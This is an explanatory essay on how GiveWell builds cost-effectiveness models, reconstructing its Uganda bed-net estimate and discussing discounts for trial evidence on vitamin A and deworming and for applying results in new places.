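# GiveWell's cost-effectiveness method and why it is hard to apply to AI safety grants

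## What GiveWell does and how one of its models is built

GiveWell is a US nonprofit that looks for programs that save or improve lives at low cost and directs donors' money to them. Elie Hassenfeld, its chief executive, co-founded it in 2007. It works almost entirely on health and poverty in low- and middle-income countries. For most of the grants it considers, its researchers build a cost-effectiveness analysis (CEA), a spreadsheet model that divides the estimated good a grant does by its cost. GiveWell publishes the spreadsheets for its main programs, so outsiders can trace a recommendation to the numbers behind it.

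People who fund other kinds of work would like something similar, including those who fund efforts to reduce risks from advanced AI and also have to choose among many plausible proposals. Whether they can use GiveWell's method depends on what goes into the spreadsheet, especially how many of its rows need outcomes that somebody has already measured. The model for mosquito nets is a good place to start because few programs have been measured as extensively.

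### Money and programs

In the twelve months from February 2025, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, donors gave $616 million, 49% more than the year before. GiveWell directed $427 million to programs in 32 countries through 128 grants, up from 55 grants the previous year. Based on its models, GiveWell forecasts that the programs it funded in that period will save about 86,000 lives.

Growth has sped up since then. In several posts from autumn 2026, including *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, GiveWell said it expected to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. (The $427 million is slightly higher because it also counts donations that people made to particular charities on GiveWell's recommendation.) Much of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has historically been the largest single donor to GiveWell's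 recommendations. Coefficient Giving (2026) raised its allocation for the year from $175 million to $1 billion and described the increase as a one-off surge.

GiveWell lists four programs as Top Charities, a status it reserves for programs with an established track record and a high likelihood of strong impact. The Against Malaria Foundation buys insecticide-treated bed nets. Malaria Consortium gives young children preventive medicine during the months when malaria spreads most. Helen Keller Intl provides vitamin A supplements, and New Incentives pays families small sums when they have their infants vaccinated. The two malaria programs have received by far the most money. GiveWell has directed more than $600 million to net campaigns and more than $500 million to the seasonal medicine, most of it through these two charities (GiveWell, 2026).

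The Top Charities received $302 million of the $397 million that GiveWell directed in 2024, but only $125 million of the $427 million it directed in 2025. The other 71% went to newer programs, health supplies, policy work and research. GiveWell attributes the shift to what the Top Charities needed that year and says its opinion of them has not changed much. Still, in autumn 2026 it advised donors to give to its All Grants Fund, which can pay for anything above its cost-effectiveness threshold, including pilots and studies. GiveWell is often less certain about individual grants from that fund because they include less proven and more experimental work. This makes them more similar to AI safety grants than grants to the Top Charities are.

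### What the models measure

In an introductory post, GiveWell describes its basic calculation as having three inputs: the cost of reaching one person, the burden of the problem (how common the harm would be among the people reached) and the effect of the program on that burden. Multiplying the burden by the effect and dividing by the cost gives the harm averted per dollar, though most of the work goes into finding defensible numbers for these inputs.

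GiveWell estimates the effect of nets from randomized trials, in which researchers use chance to decide which people or villages get a program. The two groups then differ, on average, only in whether they got the program, so researchers can attribute any later difference in health to it. GiveWell relies mainly on a 2018 review of 23 such trials of nets, which Pryce and colleagues wrote for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence.

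A grant deserves credit only for the difference it makes, so GiveWell has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. Nobody can observe this directly, and a grant has no comparison group as a trial does. Some children would have slept under a net anyway because their mother got one at a clinic, and some campaigns would have found another funder.

GiveWell also has to compare programs that avert deaths with programs that raise incomes. To do this, it measures all outcomes in "units of value", where doubling one person's consumption for one year counts as 1. The number of units it assigns to an outcome is that outcome's moral weight. *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), GiveWell's main report on nets, uses a moral weight of 116 for averting a malaria death in a child under five and 73 for averting one in anybody older. No trial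 could produce these weights, and GiveWell calls them philosophical values.

With a common scale, GiveWell can state results as multiples of a benchmark. The benchmark is the good done by giving cash to somebody who lives on $2.15 a day, which GiveWell (2026) puts at about 0.003 units of value per dollar. Turned around, one unit costs roughly $330 at the benchmark rate. A "10x" program does ten times as much good per dollar as that. (Until November 2025 GiveWell defined the benchmark by one charity's cash transfers, which is why older documents speak of multiples of cash. It considers the old and new multiples comparable.)

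The funding bar is the multiple that a grant must normally reach. As of May 2026 it was 6x, or 0.018 units per dollar, and GiveWell adjusts it partly according to how much money it expects to have. A program that only averted malaria deaths in children under five, at 116 units each, would meet the bar if it cost less than about $6,400 per death averted.

### The Uganda net model, row by row

GiveWell's working models contain many linked sheets. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, which GiveWell published in December 2023, includes a much shorter version of one of them, for an Against Malaria Foundation net campaign in Uganda. The short version has about a dozen rows and a final result of 18x. It omits the intermediate steps, so the arithmetic below is a reconstruction from the rounded inputs, plus the moral weight of 116 and the benchmark of 0.003.

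| Step | Calculation | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Children under five reached | $1,000,000 ÷ $22 | about 45,500 |
| Child-years of protection | × 2.0 years | about 90,900 |
| Malaria deaths expected without nets | × 0.6% per year | 545 |
| Deaths averted | × 51% | 278 |
| Units of value from those deaths | × 116 | about 32,300 |
| Adding older people's deaths and later income | × (1 + 0.15 + 0.71) | about 60,000 |
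| Remaining adjustments | × 1.38 × 0.96 × 0.67 | about 53,300 |
| Units of value per dollar | ÷ $1,000,000 | 0.053 |
| Multiple of the benchmark | ÷ 0.003 | 17.8 |

The grant size is arbitrary. In this model, a $2 million grant would reach twice as many children and have the same multiple.

The $22 is the cost of protecting one child under five, which takes more than one net. GiveWell estimates that delivering a net in Uganda costs $4.25, that people use only 63% of the nets they receive, that 1.8 people sleep under each net in use, and that 17% of the population is under five. Multiplying the last three figures shows that each delivered net protects about 0.19 of a child under five. Protecting one such child therefore takes a little over five nets, which cost $22 to deliver. Older people sleep under the same nets, and the model counts them in a separate row further down.

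The estimate of 2.0 years of effective cover accounts for nets tearing, people throwing them away, and the insecticide fading. GiveWell took the figure from studies that tracked nets in homes. For comparison, the World Health Organization calls a net long-lasting only if it stays effective for three years in use.

The next row is the malaria burden. The places with the most malaria tend not to keep reliable records of why people die, so GiveWell starts from the Global Burden of Disease project, which uses statistical models to estimate deaths by cause and country. GiveWell then adds 0.75 of a death for every death that the project assigns to malaria. It reasons that malaria weakens children who then die of something else, and that malaria control has often cut child mortality by more than the malaria deaths alone would explain. GiveWell calls the 0.75 a highly uncertain best guess. The resulting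 yearly risk is 0.6% for a child without a net, so about 545 of the protected children would have died over the two years without the campaign.

The 51% effect starts from the pooled trials, which found that distributing nets cut malaria cases by 45%. GiveWell adjusts that figure for local conditions such as insecticide resistance in mosquitoes (it also shrinks trial results when it doubts them), and applies the outcome to deaths. That leaves 278 deaths averted, at about $3,600 each. As a formula, the model up to this point is:

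deaths averted = (grant ÷ cost per child) × years of cover × yearly malaria mortality × effect

The remaining steps are conversions and adjustments, including rows that add other benefits. GiveWell labeled these rows as percentages of the program's impact, with 15% for older people's deaths and 71% for later income, but they must be additions measured against the value of preventing young children's deaths. If they were shares of the total, children's deaths would make up only 14% of it and the bottom line would be near 70x. The full report on nets also supports reading them as additions. For Uganda, it attributes 59% of the total to young children's deaths, 9% to older people's deaths and 32% to income, and 9 is about 15% of 59.

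The extra money these children are likely to earn as adults counts for 71% as much as the lives saved among them. The estimate is based on two studies of old malaria eradication campaigns, both of which found higher incomes later on. GiveWell cuts their combined result by 70% before using it, and says it is still nervous about how much of the total depends on this row.

The last three adjustments are +38% for benefits and downsides that the main rows leave out, −4% for factors specific to the charity, and −33% because other funders might have paid for some of the nets. The model multiplies these adjustments rather than adding them, so together they lower the estimate by about 11% (1.38 × 0.96 × 0.67 ≈ 0.89).

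### How well the reconstruction fits

The result, 17.8x, is close to the published 18x, but partly by luck, because the benchmark of 0.003 is a rounded number. In a spreadsheet from the same period that also contains the 116, GiveWell values cash transfers at 0.0034 units per dollar, and dividing by that gives 15.7x. Rounding elsewhere could close much of the gap. For example, a mortality rate printed as 0.6% could be anywhere from 0.55% to 0.65%, and using the top of that range would raise 15.7x to 17x. The reconstruction is therefore good evidence of how the rows fit together, but weaker evidence of their exact values.

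One number in the published table is inconsistent with the others. GiveWell lists a cost of $22 per child under five reached and a total of 65,838 children, but $1 million at $22 each reaches only about 45,500. Reaching 65,838 would require a cost of about $15 each, which would put the final result nearer 26x than 18x. The child count is almost certainly the mistake, because the $22 reproduces the published result and the 65,838 does not. It may come from another version of the model, since GiveWell notes that it copied part of the table from a model it had not yet made public and that the final estimates might differ.

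The figures in GiveWell's full report on nets, also from December 2023, differ slightly. The report uses a cost of $22.15 per child, about 45,000 children reached, yearly mortality of 0.64% and the same 51% effect. It puts the cost per child's death averted at about $3,400 before the later adjustments, and the final cost per death averted at about $5,000. The final cost-effectiveness estimate is 15.5x, down from 18x. Much of that drop comes from the income row, which fell from 71% to 54% of the value of averting the children's deaths.

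All of this is for Uganda, and the results vary widely by country. According to GiveWell's records, an earlier version of the 2023 model put nets at 15.3x in Uganda, 17.3x in Guinea and 4.8x in Chad. The charity is the same and the product is much the same, but the estimated good per dollar differs more than threefold. GiveWell therefore evaluates nets in a particular place at a particular time, given the malaria, mosquitoes and other funders there, rather than nets in general.

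### What has changed in the net model since 2023

GiveWell has published newer tables of the same kind for other places. *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns*, which explains a December 2024 grant, includes one for Nigeria. GiveWell (2026) includes another in its explanation of an August 2025 grant for Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

| Input | Uganda, short table (2023) | Uganda, full report (2023) | Nigeria (December 2024) | Ituri, DRC (August 2025) |
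|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $22 | $22.15 | $20.20 | $24 |
| Children who would have slept under a net anyway | no separate row | no separate row | 22% | 24% |
| Years of effective cover | 2.0 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Yearly malaria mortality, under five | 0.6% | 0.64% | 0.68% | 1.1% |
| Effect on malaria deaths | 51% | 51% | 55% | 50% |
| Adjustment for displacing other funders | −33% | −32% | −15% | −4% |
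| Multiple of the benchmark | 18x | 15.5x | 15x | 16x |

Some of the differences reflect local conditions, such as Ituri having far more malaria than Uganda. The row for children who would have had a net anyway differs because GiveWell changed its estimate. It had assumed, without trying to check, that only 5% to 10% of people would get nets without a campaign, about the same as in the original trials. After looking at survey data and talking to experts, its researchers arrived at an estimate of 25% to 30% of young children. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, which reports on an effort to find faults in its own research, says the correction lowers the cost-effectiveness of nets by 20% to 25%. The correction did not change any grant decision.

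In GiveWell's Ituri model, a grant of $9.6 million at $24 per child reaches 400,000 children, but GiveWell counts only the 300,000 or so who would otherwise have had no net. The nets protect each of those children for 1.5 years. Yearly malaria mortality is 1.1%, and the nets avert half of those deaths. The grant therefore averts about 2,500 deaths, at $3,800 per death averted before adjustments.

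If we use the Ituri figures for those two rows (24% and 1.5 years) in the Uganda reconstruction and change nothing else, the result falls from about 18x to about 10x. This is a crude exercise, because the old model already allowed for a few people getting nets elsewhere and GiveWell has since revised other inputs upward. But it shows how much the result can depend on inputs such as how long a net lasts.

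The most heavily researched version of the model so far is for GiveWell's largest grant, $276 million for nets across the DRC, which it approved in May 2026. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) again estimates 16x, with yearly malaria mortality of 0.88% and about 25% of children sleeping under nets if there were no campaigns. Nets there stay in good condition for around 18 months. The grant will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits itself with only 46 million, mainly because the Global Fund, the big international malaria funder, would otherwise have bought some nets with money it can now spend on delivery. GiveWell expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths.

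The sources on this grant also show how GiveWell now estimates the burden of malaria. It averaged three estimates of the share of children in the DRC who die before the age of five, where it used to rely on one database for child mortality. The estimates were 6.8% from the Global Burden of Disease project, 9.0% from a United Nations group, and 9.3% from a recent household survey, for an average of 8.4%. GiveWell then estimated that malaria directly causes 35.5% of those deaths and contributes to another 0.569 deaths for each direct one (the successor to the 0.75 in the Uganda model), for a total of about 56%. As a rough check, it cites a study in Sierra Leone, where researchers took tissue samples from children who had died and found malaria among the causes in 43% of cases.

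GiveWell also measured the effect of nets in places where it had already funded them. Because campaigns in the DRC reach provinces at different times, its researchers could compare households that live fairly near each other but on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths overall. The protection declined over time as fewer children slept under nets. More than 80% of children under one did so just after a campaign and around 50% two years later, and the predicted figure after three years was about 20%. An independent researcher has since repeated the border comparison, and GiveWell is reviewing the results. The comparison is not a randomized trial, and households on two sides of a border can differ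 in other ways, but it checks the forecast against actual deaths from the same country and the same kind of campaign.

### What GiveWell uses the numbers for

On its page about cost-effectiveness, GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and says people should not take them literally. That includes its estimates that a net campaign in Uganda does 15.5 or 18 times as much good as cash. GiveWell publishes the figures anyway because they let it compare a grant with others it has made or considered, and because building a model makes staff think through questions they might otherwise skip. In its introductory post, GiveWell also says it does not expect the bottom lines to be literally true but finds them useful for comparing programs.

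Cost-effectiveness estimates are GiveWell's most important single input, but when two programs come out close together, it also relies on other considerations, such as an organization's track record. It may fund a grant slightly below the bar if the case is strong in ways the model misses, or turn down one slightly above. The models are mainly meant to show whether a program clears the bar. Ranking the programs that do is secondary at best, so it would hardly matter to a decision about Uganda whether the true figure was 18x or 15.5x.

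## How far GiveWell trusts a trial result

GiveWell's estimate for mosquito nets starts from a pooled result of randomized trials. GiveWell kept 95% of the measured effect before allowing for local conditions, according to *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022) by SoGive, a smaller charity evaluator. GiveWell is far more skeptical about deworming, in which schools give children tablets against parasitic worms. A long-running study in Kenya found that deworming raised people's income as adults by about 10%, and GiveWell keeps only 13% of that increase.

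GiveWell calls these factors internal validity adjustments or replicability adjustments. They estimate how much of the published effect researchers would find on average if they could repeat the same study many times, without flaws, in the same place and with the same kind of people. GiveWell adjusts separately for whether the program would work as well somewhere else.

### Why published effects tend to be too large

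Random assignment makes two groups alike only on average. In any single trial, one group may happen to contain more of the healthier children, and the estimate will be wrong. Such errors are as likely to shrink an effect as to inflate it. But published results tend to overstate effects because researchers are more likely to write up a trial that seemed to work, and funders are more likely to hear of it. Weak design can add to the problem, for example if many people drop out or the two groups differed from the start.

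Small studies are especially prone to exaggerating effects. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, explains why in its guide *Replicability and Generalisability*, drawing on work by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. A small study has low power, meaning that it will often miss a real effect. It tends to detect the effect only when chance has made it look bigger than it is.

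Suppose a program truly raises income by 2%, and a study of it has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is roughly how far its estimate will typically be from the truth. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means an estimate of at least 7.8% in either direction. Any significant result from this study will therefore be far from the true 2%. About 8% of the time the study will give a significant result, and the average size of those results will be about 9.6%, almost five times the true effect. Around one in eleven of them will show a fall in income instead of a rise. Gelman and Carlin call the exaggeration a Type M error, for magnitude, and the wrong direction a Type S error, for sign.

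Cutting a study's standard error from 4 percentage points to 0.5 would take about 64 times as many participants. Studies of that size would detect a true effect of 2% about 98% of the time, and their statistically significant estimates would average almost exactly 2%.

The calculation only works because the example states the true effect. If the program really raised income by 10%, the small study's finding of 10% would not be an exaggeration. Anyone who wants to correct a published result therefore needs some idea of what effect was plausible before the study.

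### From seasonal malaria medicine to deworming

In December 2023, GiveWell explained how it treats the evidence for several of its programs.

| Program | Main evidence | Share of the published effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Randomized trials with consistent results | Nearly all |
| Vitamin A supplements | Randomized trials with very mixed results | 74% |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | Studies without random assignment | "Relatively steep" discount; the model was not yet public |
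| Deworming | One experiment in Kenya, with follow-ups for 20 years | 13% |

For seasonal malaria medicine, GiveWell relies on a 2012 Cochrane review of trials that seemed well run and broadly consistent. Few participants dropped out, and the groups were similar at the start. GiveWell also thinks it understands how the medicine prevents deaths. In a spreadsheet called *Comparing VAS mortality reduction to other interventions*, its researchers put the reduction in malaria cases at 75% and count 95% of that effect. They then assume that malaria deaths fall in the same proportion as cases. The 95% reflects their trust in the measured effect on illness and doesn't account for any doubt about this assumption.

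By contrast, many trials of vitamin A supplements measured deaths directly, but it is hard to say why the supplements would prevent so many. GiveWell starts from a 2017 Cochrane review, which pooled mortality results from 19 trials with about 1.2 million children in total and found a 24% reduction in mortality.

The "74% adjustment" means that GiveWell keeps 74% of the effect, not that it cuts 74%. The model in GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2024) lists the same step as −25%. For Guinea, GiveWell first divides the 24% by 87%, the share of children in the trials who actually got the supplements, which gives about 27% for a child who takes them. It then removes 25% of that for doubts about the trials, and 71% of what remains because children in Guinea today differ from those in the trials. The result is a 6% reduction in mortality, the figure in the model. Keeping only 26% at the first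 cut would have given about 2%.

GiveWell's first reason for the 25% cut is the size of the effect. In its comparison spreadsheet, vitamin A reduces deaths per treated child by 28%, compared with 24% for nets and 16% for azithromycin, an antibiotic. Only about 59% of the children in the vitamin A trials were deficient, and they presumably gained the most. If the supplements did nothing for the others, they must have cut deaths among deficient children by 47%. GiveWell finds that figure hard to believe, as well as the 38% implied by its own guess that the other children gained a third as much.

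The likely mechanism doesn't account for the effect either. Researchers think that vitamin A mainly prevents deaths from measles and diarrhea, but the Cochrane review found that it cut deaths from each by only 12%, and the measles result was not statistically significant. GiveWell very roughly estimates that the two diseases caused about 34% of child deaths where the trials took place. Cutting that share by 12% would lower total mortality by about 4%, well below 24%. This comparison is weak because fewer trials reported causes of death, but like the others, it gives some reason to doubt the 24% figure.

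The trials also disagree. Six of the 19 found little or no benefit, or slightly more deaths among the children who got vitamin A. The largest, a trial in India called DEVTA with about a million children, found 4% fewer deaths, a difference that could easily have been chance. GiveWell suspects that DEVTA reached fewer children than the 86% its researchers reported. But the true share would have to be below 20% to explain the whole gap between DEVTA and the other trials, and GiveWell considers that unlikely.

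DEVTA's weight in the pooled result depends on the statistical method. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that the true effect is the same everywhere, so DEVTA, the biggest trial, gets over 60% of the weight and the pooled reduction is 12%. A random-effects analysis allows the effect to differ between places, so DEVTA gets about 14% of the weight and the pooled reduction is 24%. GiveWell uses the 24% because it thinks the effect probably does vary. That seems reasonable given how different the trial settings were, but the choice doubles the estimate, so it matters more than the 25% discount applied afterwards. SoGive's *Vitamin A Supplementation Intervention Report* uses the same 24% and applies a 15% discount to reflect uncertainty about this choice.

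GiveWell has since reworked the starting figure. Two researchers, Rafe Meager and Witold Więcek, found signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and their statistical correction halved the estimated effect. GiveWell then pooled only the 11 large trials designed to measure deaths. Its April 2026 podcast episode, *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs*, explains that trials that big would be very hard to hide from other researchers in the field, and that two scientists who had run vitamin A trials were confident no others existed. The 11 trials give a 19% reduction in deaths, and GiveWell no longer adjusts for publication bias. The scientists' word is informal evidence, but it bears directly on whether unpublished trials exist, while a statistical correction relies on indirect evidence from the pattern of published results.

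The new starting figure also changed the discount. GiveWell's *Helen Keller International — Vitamin A Supplementation (August & September 2024)* (2025) lists it as −20%, because the old −25% was partly meant to cover publication bias. Before the other corrections, the discounted effect still fell from 18% (75% of 24%) to about 15% (80% of 19%), because GiveWell had lowered its estimate of what the supplements did in the trials. The smaller discount is therefore not a sign that GiveWell trusts the trials more.

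GiveWell has no randomized trials of treatment for acute malnutrition, because leaving a control group of severely malnourished children untreated would be unethical. It relies instead on non-randomized comparisons, in which the groups of children may differ in ways that also affect their chance of survival. For example, families who bring a child to a clinic may also be better able to feed and care for that child. Researchers can correct only for the differences they have measured. GiveWell thinks the remaining bias probably makes treatment look more effective than it is.

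### Why GiveWell discounts deworming so heavily

The deworming result comes from schools in Kenya's Busia district, where the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer compared children who got tablets earlier with children who got them later. The earlier group had about 2.4 more years of treatment. Researchers followed up around 10, 15 and 20 years later, and the combined results suggest that the extra treatment raised income and spending by 10.9%. SoGive uses a standard error of 6.6 percentage points for this estimate, so it falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

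GiveWell gives two main reasons for its discount. Nobody has reproduced the income result anywhere else, and the intermediate effects researchers measured seem too small to produce it. The treated children got about 0.15 more years of schooling. SoGive estimates that a full extra year of school raises earnings by about 8.3% in poorer countries, so the extra schooling would explain a gain of only about 1.2%. Taken at face value, the Busia result would mean that a few years of cheap tablets raise income by more than a full extra year of school does. The children in the experiment did not gain weight overall, and other trials of deworming show little effect on health or learning.

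The experiment has held up fairly well to scrutiny. Schools were not assigned strictly at random, but David Roodman, a senior adviser to GiveWell, ran many tests and found little sign that the groups had differed at the start. He also found that the benefits were largest where worms were most common, as one would expect if the tablets caused them. Another study found that children born in the treated communities during the experiment did better on cognitive tests ten years later, especially if they had older siblings at school at the time. GiveWell therefore discounts the result more because it is surprising and has little other support than because of any known flaw in the research.

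Alternatively, the experiment may have raised incomes through something other than curing worms. Parents may have sent their children to school more often because the school was handing out medicine, and the children may have kept attending more often afterward. Even a perfect repeat of the experiment would then show higher incomes.

### How GiveWell arrives at a number

The standard way to combine a surprising result with earlier expectations is Bayesian. One starts with a prior, which is an estimate made before seeing the result, along with a measure of how uncertain it is. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the combined estimate is a weighted average:

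best estimate = w × study result + (1 − w) × prior

w = (prior's standard deviation)² ÷ [(prior's standard deviation)² + (study's standard error)²]

A noisy study gets little weight, and so does any study when the prior is confident.

GiveWell reasons along these lines but doesn't normally do the calculation. For deworming, its prior was an income gain of about 1%. The Kenyan study found a gain of 10.9%, and GiveWell raised its estimate to 1.4%, which is 13% of the study's result. This amounts to giving the study about 4% of the weight and the prior 96%. With the standard error that SoGive uses, GiveWell's conclusion implies a prior with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, meaning GiveWell was already fairly sure that the true effect was small.

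GiveWell used several methods to arrive at the 13%. It estimated how much deworming might raise income through better nutrition, schooling and cognition, and combined each estimate with the Kenyan result. It also made a series of rough numerical judgments about how far to believe the study, and a simple overall guess. The first method gave 15%, but SoGive found what looks like an error in it. GiveWell's own simulation implied an income gain of 0.36% through nutrition, while the published calculation used 1.2%. With the smaller number, the first method gives 12.7%. The error probably made little difference, because GiveWell also gave some weight to its other methods and ended up at 13% anyway.

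Staff judgment played a large part. In an older version of the model, 15 staff members each entered their own factor for deworming. Eleven of them chose 11%, and the rest ranged from 7% to 25%. GiveWell's *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* puts the reasonable range at 5% to 30% and describes serious limits to every available method. The income part of the deworming estimate rises in proportion to this factor, so it is six times as large at 30% as at 5%.

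GiveWell has defended the informal approach by arguing that writing down a distribution for every input would take a lot of time, that the distributions would still be subjective, and that the models would have to move from spreadsheets into statistical software that fewer people can read. It concedes that a formal method might make its adjustments more consistent between programs.

### Two more systematic approaches

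Founders Pledge tries to base its discounts on general evidence about how studies go wrong. Its researchers use a study's power and likely bias to estimate how inflated the effect is, and separately consider whether the effect might have the wrong sign. They estimate that a typical effect of the kind they use should be multiplied by about 0.5 to 0.6, though they stress that this varies widely. This multiplier is lower than GiveWell's for nets or vitamin A, but Founders Pledge often evaluates programs with much less research behind them.

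A typical factor is a useful starting point when nobody has time to study a program in depth, but it would be a poor substitute for doing so. Applied to deworming, it would leave an income gain of 5% to 7%, about four times GiveWell's estimate. The more detailed version of the method requires researchers to guess the size of the true effect before they can work out how much a study exaggerates it, because the study's power depends on that size. Founders Pledge therefore tells its researchers to form a baseline estimate independent of the study, and admits that power is often so hard to calculate that the approach may prove impractical.

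SoGive did the Bayesian calculation for deworming in full. It first cut the Kenyan result from 10.9% to 3.66% by counting only the share of the increase that came from self-employment, because some of the treated children may have got better jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people. It then made three priors from other evidence, one for each way deworming might raise income, and updated each with the 3.66%.

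| Mechanism | Income gain expected beforehand | After including the Kenyan result | Share of 10.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gain | 0.64% | 0.68% | 6.2% |
| Schooling | 1.25% | 1.33% | 12.2% |
| Cognition | 0.23% | 0.39% | 3.6% |

The Kenyan result barely changes the weight-gain estimate, because the study's standard deviation is 6.6 points and the prior's is 0.8. The formula above therefore gives the study a weight of about 1.4%. SoGive averaged the three rows, giving the most weight to the most precise, and got an overall factor of 7.2%. That implies an income gain of 0.8%, compared with GiveWell's 1.4%.

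In SoGive's breakdown of the difference, the argument about jobs alone lowered the factor from the corrected 12.7% to 8.6%, and all the other changes together lowered it further to 7.2%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether one worker's gain is another's loss, which more precise data from the same participants could not settle. SoGive's method is more explicit than GiveWell's, but it still depends on a judgment about how much a small gain in a child's weight raises later earnings. The overall factor is very sensitive to the size of this effect, and SoGive says the evidence on it is limited.

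### Whether anybody can check the discount

A lot of money can depend on these judgments. GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)* (2025), which explains a grant of $23.6 million, estimates that supplements reduce child mortality in Guinea by 5%. GiveWell's researchers thought there was a one in four chance that the true figure was below 1.1%, and the same chance that it was above 9.6%. Changing only this input moves the program in Guinea from 2x to 20x, and the funding bar at the time was 8x. (Those figures also include doubts about whether the old trials apply in Guinea today.)

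GiveWell acknowledges that it almost never observes a program's true effect, so it can rarely check whether a discount was right. It thinks removing 87% of the deworming result makes its model more accurate, but says it could be correcting too much or too little. It hopes to learn more from follow-up data and from checking how past grants turned out. Testing the deworming discount directly would require repeating the experiment and waiting up to 20 years to measure the participants' incomes.

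A new vitamin A trial would be quicker, and GiveWell has been exploring one with researchers at the University of California, San Francisco. Fewer children now die or lack vitamin A, so a trial would need more than a million children in all but a few places. GiveWell already pays for supplements in the places best suited to a trial, and it believes that taking supplements away from children to create a control group would be wrong. As of April 2026, the prospects for a trial did not look good.

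Some indirect evidence suggests that people can tell which findings to distrust. Founders Pledge cites a 2019 study of prediction markets, in which participants bet on whether 24 psychology findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The markets predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. But participants were less willing to predict the size of the effects, which GiveWell needs to know.

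GiveWell adjusts individual inputs to its model, mainly because it thinks a single input is easier to judge than a final result. Its researchers feel they have some sense of how much deworming could plausibly raise a person's income, since they can compare it with things like schooling. They have much less sense of how many times better than cash a deworming program ought to be. If they instead put every published number into the model unchanged and shrank only the final result, they could not say what they believed about deworming and income, and they would be more likely to miss a mistake in one of the inputs.

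This is a good argument for making the adjustments publicly. SoGive could find the apparent error in the nutrition estimate because GiveWell had published that step separately. It is a weaker argument that the adjustments are accurate, since people can still misjudge a number they find easy to judge. GiveWell and SoGive are fairly close on vitamin A, where they keep 74% and 85% of the same result, and further apart on deworming, where they keep 13% and 7.2%. Even close agreement would be limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because SoGive read many of the same studies and built its deworming estimate on GiveWell's model.

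## Applying trial results to other places and programs

Even a perfect trial only measures a program's effect on the people who took part. GiveWell usually funds programs in other places, often decades later and through other organizations. Most of the vitamin A trials took place in the 1980s and 1990s in countries such as Nepal, Indonesia and Ghana, while GiveWell now pays for supplements in Guinea, Niger and Mali. GiveWell uses external validity adjustments to correct for differences in the people treated and in how the program works.

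The differences can be large. Founders Pledge cites the economist Eva Vivalt (2020), who compared the predicted effects of development programs with the effects that other studies found. The median gap was about 99%, roughly the gap between a predicted gain of 10% and a measured gain of 5%. Some of this is chance, since two small studies of a program would produce different results even in the same village. But Founders Pledge thinks that differences in setting probably matter more to a program's success than flaws in the original study, although there is far less evidence about differences in setting.

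### What carries over and what stays local

GiveWell usually assumes that a program will have the same relative effect in a new place as it had in the trial, and applies that effect to the local rate of death or disease. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 children died each year where a trial took place, and the program cut deaths by 25%, saving 5 children per 1,000. In a place with 8 deaths per 1,000, the same 25% would save 2, so each dollar would do 40% as much good if the cost per child were the same.

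A trial's percentage reduction in child deaths won't apply in another place if children there die of different causes. For example, a program might halve deaths from one disease, which caused 10 of the 20 deaths per 1,000 children in the trial but causes only 2 of the 8 in the new place. The program would then save 1 child per 1,000 in the new place, reducing total deaths by 12.5% instead of 25%. GiveWell can avoid this problem for malaria nets by applying the effect only to malaria-related deaths. That is harder for vitamin A because researchers are unsure which deaths the supplements prevent.

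Other programs may also have already reduced the disease burden that a new program targets. In Burkina Faso, GiveWell estimated that children eligible for the new malaria vaccine account for 60% of deaths under five, that about 60% of them would get it, and that it would cut their mortality by 40%. GiveWell multiplied these figures to estimate that vaccines would prevent about 14% of malaria deaths before its nets arrived. It adjusts for such overlaps when it expects them to shrink the burden by more than 10%.

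The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out formal conditions for carrying an effect from one population to another, for example in *External Validity* (2014). In the simplest case, one divides people into types, takes the trial's effect on each type, and averages these effects using the mix of types in the new place:

effect in the new place = sum over all types of (effect on that type in the trial × that type's share in the new place)

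Adjusting a trial's result for a new place gives the right answer only if people of the same type would respond in the same way in both places. Researchers therefore have to know which differences matter and have data on them for both places. GiveWell informally tries to account for such differences when it adjusts its vitamin A estimates.

### Vitamin A in Guinea today

The 71% cut that GiveWell made for Guinea in its 2024 report on vitamin A has two parts. The first is a 53% cut for vitamin A deficiency, which affected about 59% of the children in the trials and affects an estimated 28% of children in Guinea today. The second is a 52% cut for differences in causes of death. Measles and diarrhea account for a 65% smaller share of child deaths in Guinea than in the trials, while the share from all infectious diseases is 2% higher. GiveWell averages these two changes with weights of 80% and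 20%, because it guesses that 80% of the benefit comes through measles and diarrhea and 20% through other infections.

Multiplying the two parts leaves about 23% of the effect. Deficiency and disease probably tend to decline together, so multiplying would partly count the same improvement twice. GiveWell therefore raises the result by a quarter, to 29%, which is a cut of 71%. Elsewhere, the cut ranged from 41% in Madagascar to 79% in Nigeria's Benue State.

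Scaling the effect in proportion to deficiency means assuming that supplements do nothing for children who aren't deficient. But when GiveWell judged whether the trial results were plausible, it guessed that those children gained a third as much as deficient children. If we put that guess into the formula above, and assume that both groups were otherwise equally likely to die, the adjustment for lower deficiency cuts the effect by about 28% instead of 53%. With everything else unchanged, the supplements would reduce child mortality in Guinea by about 9% instead of 6%.

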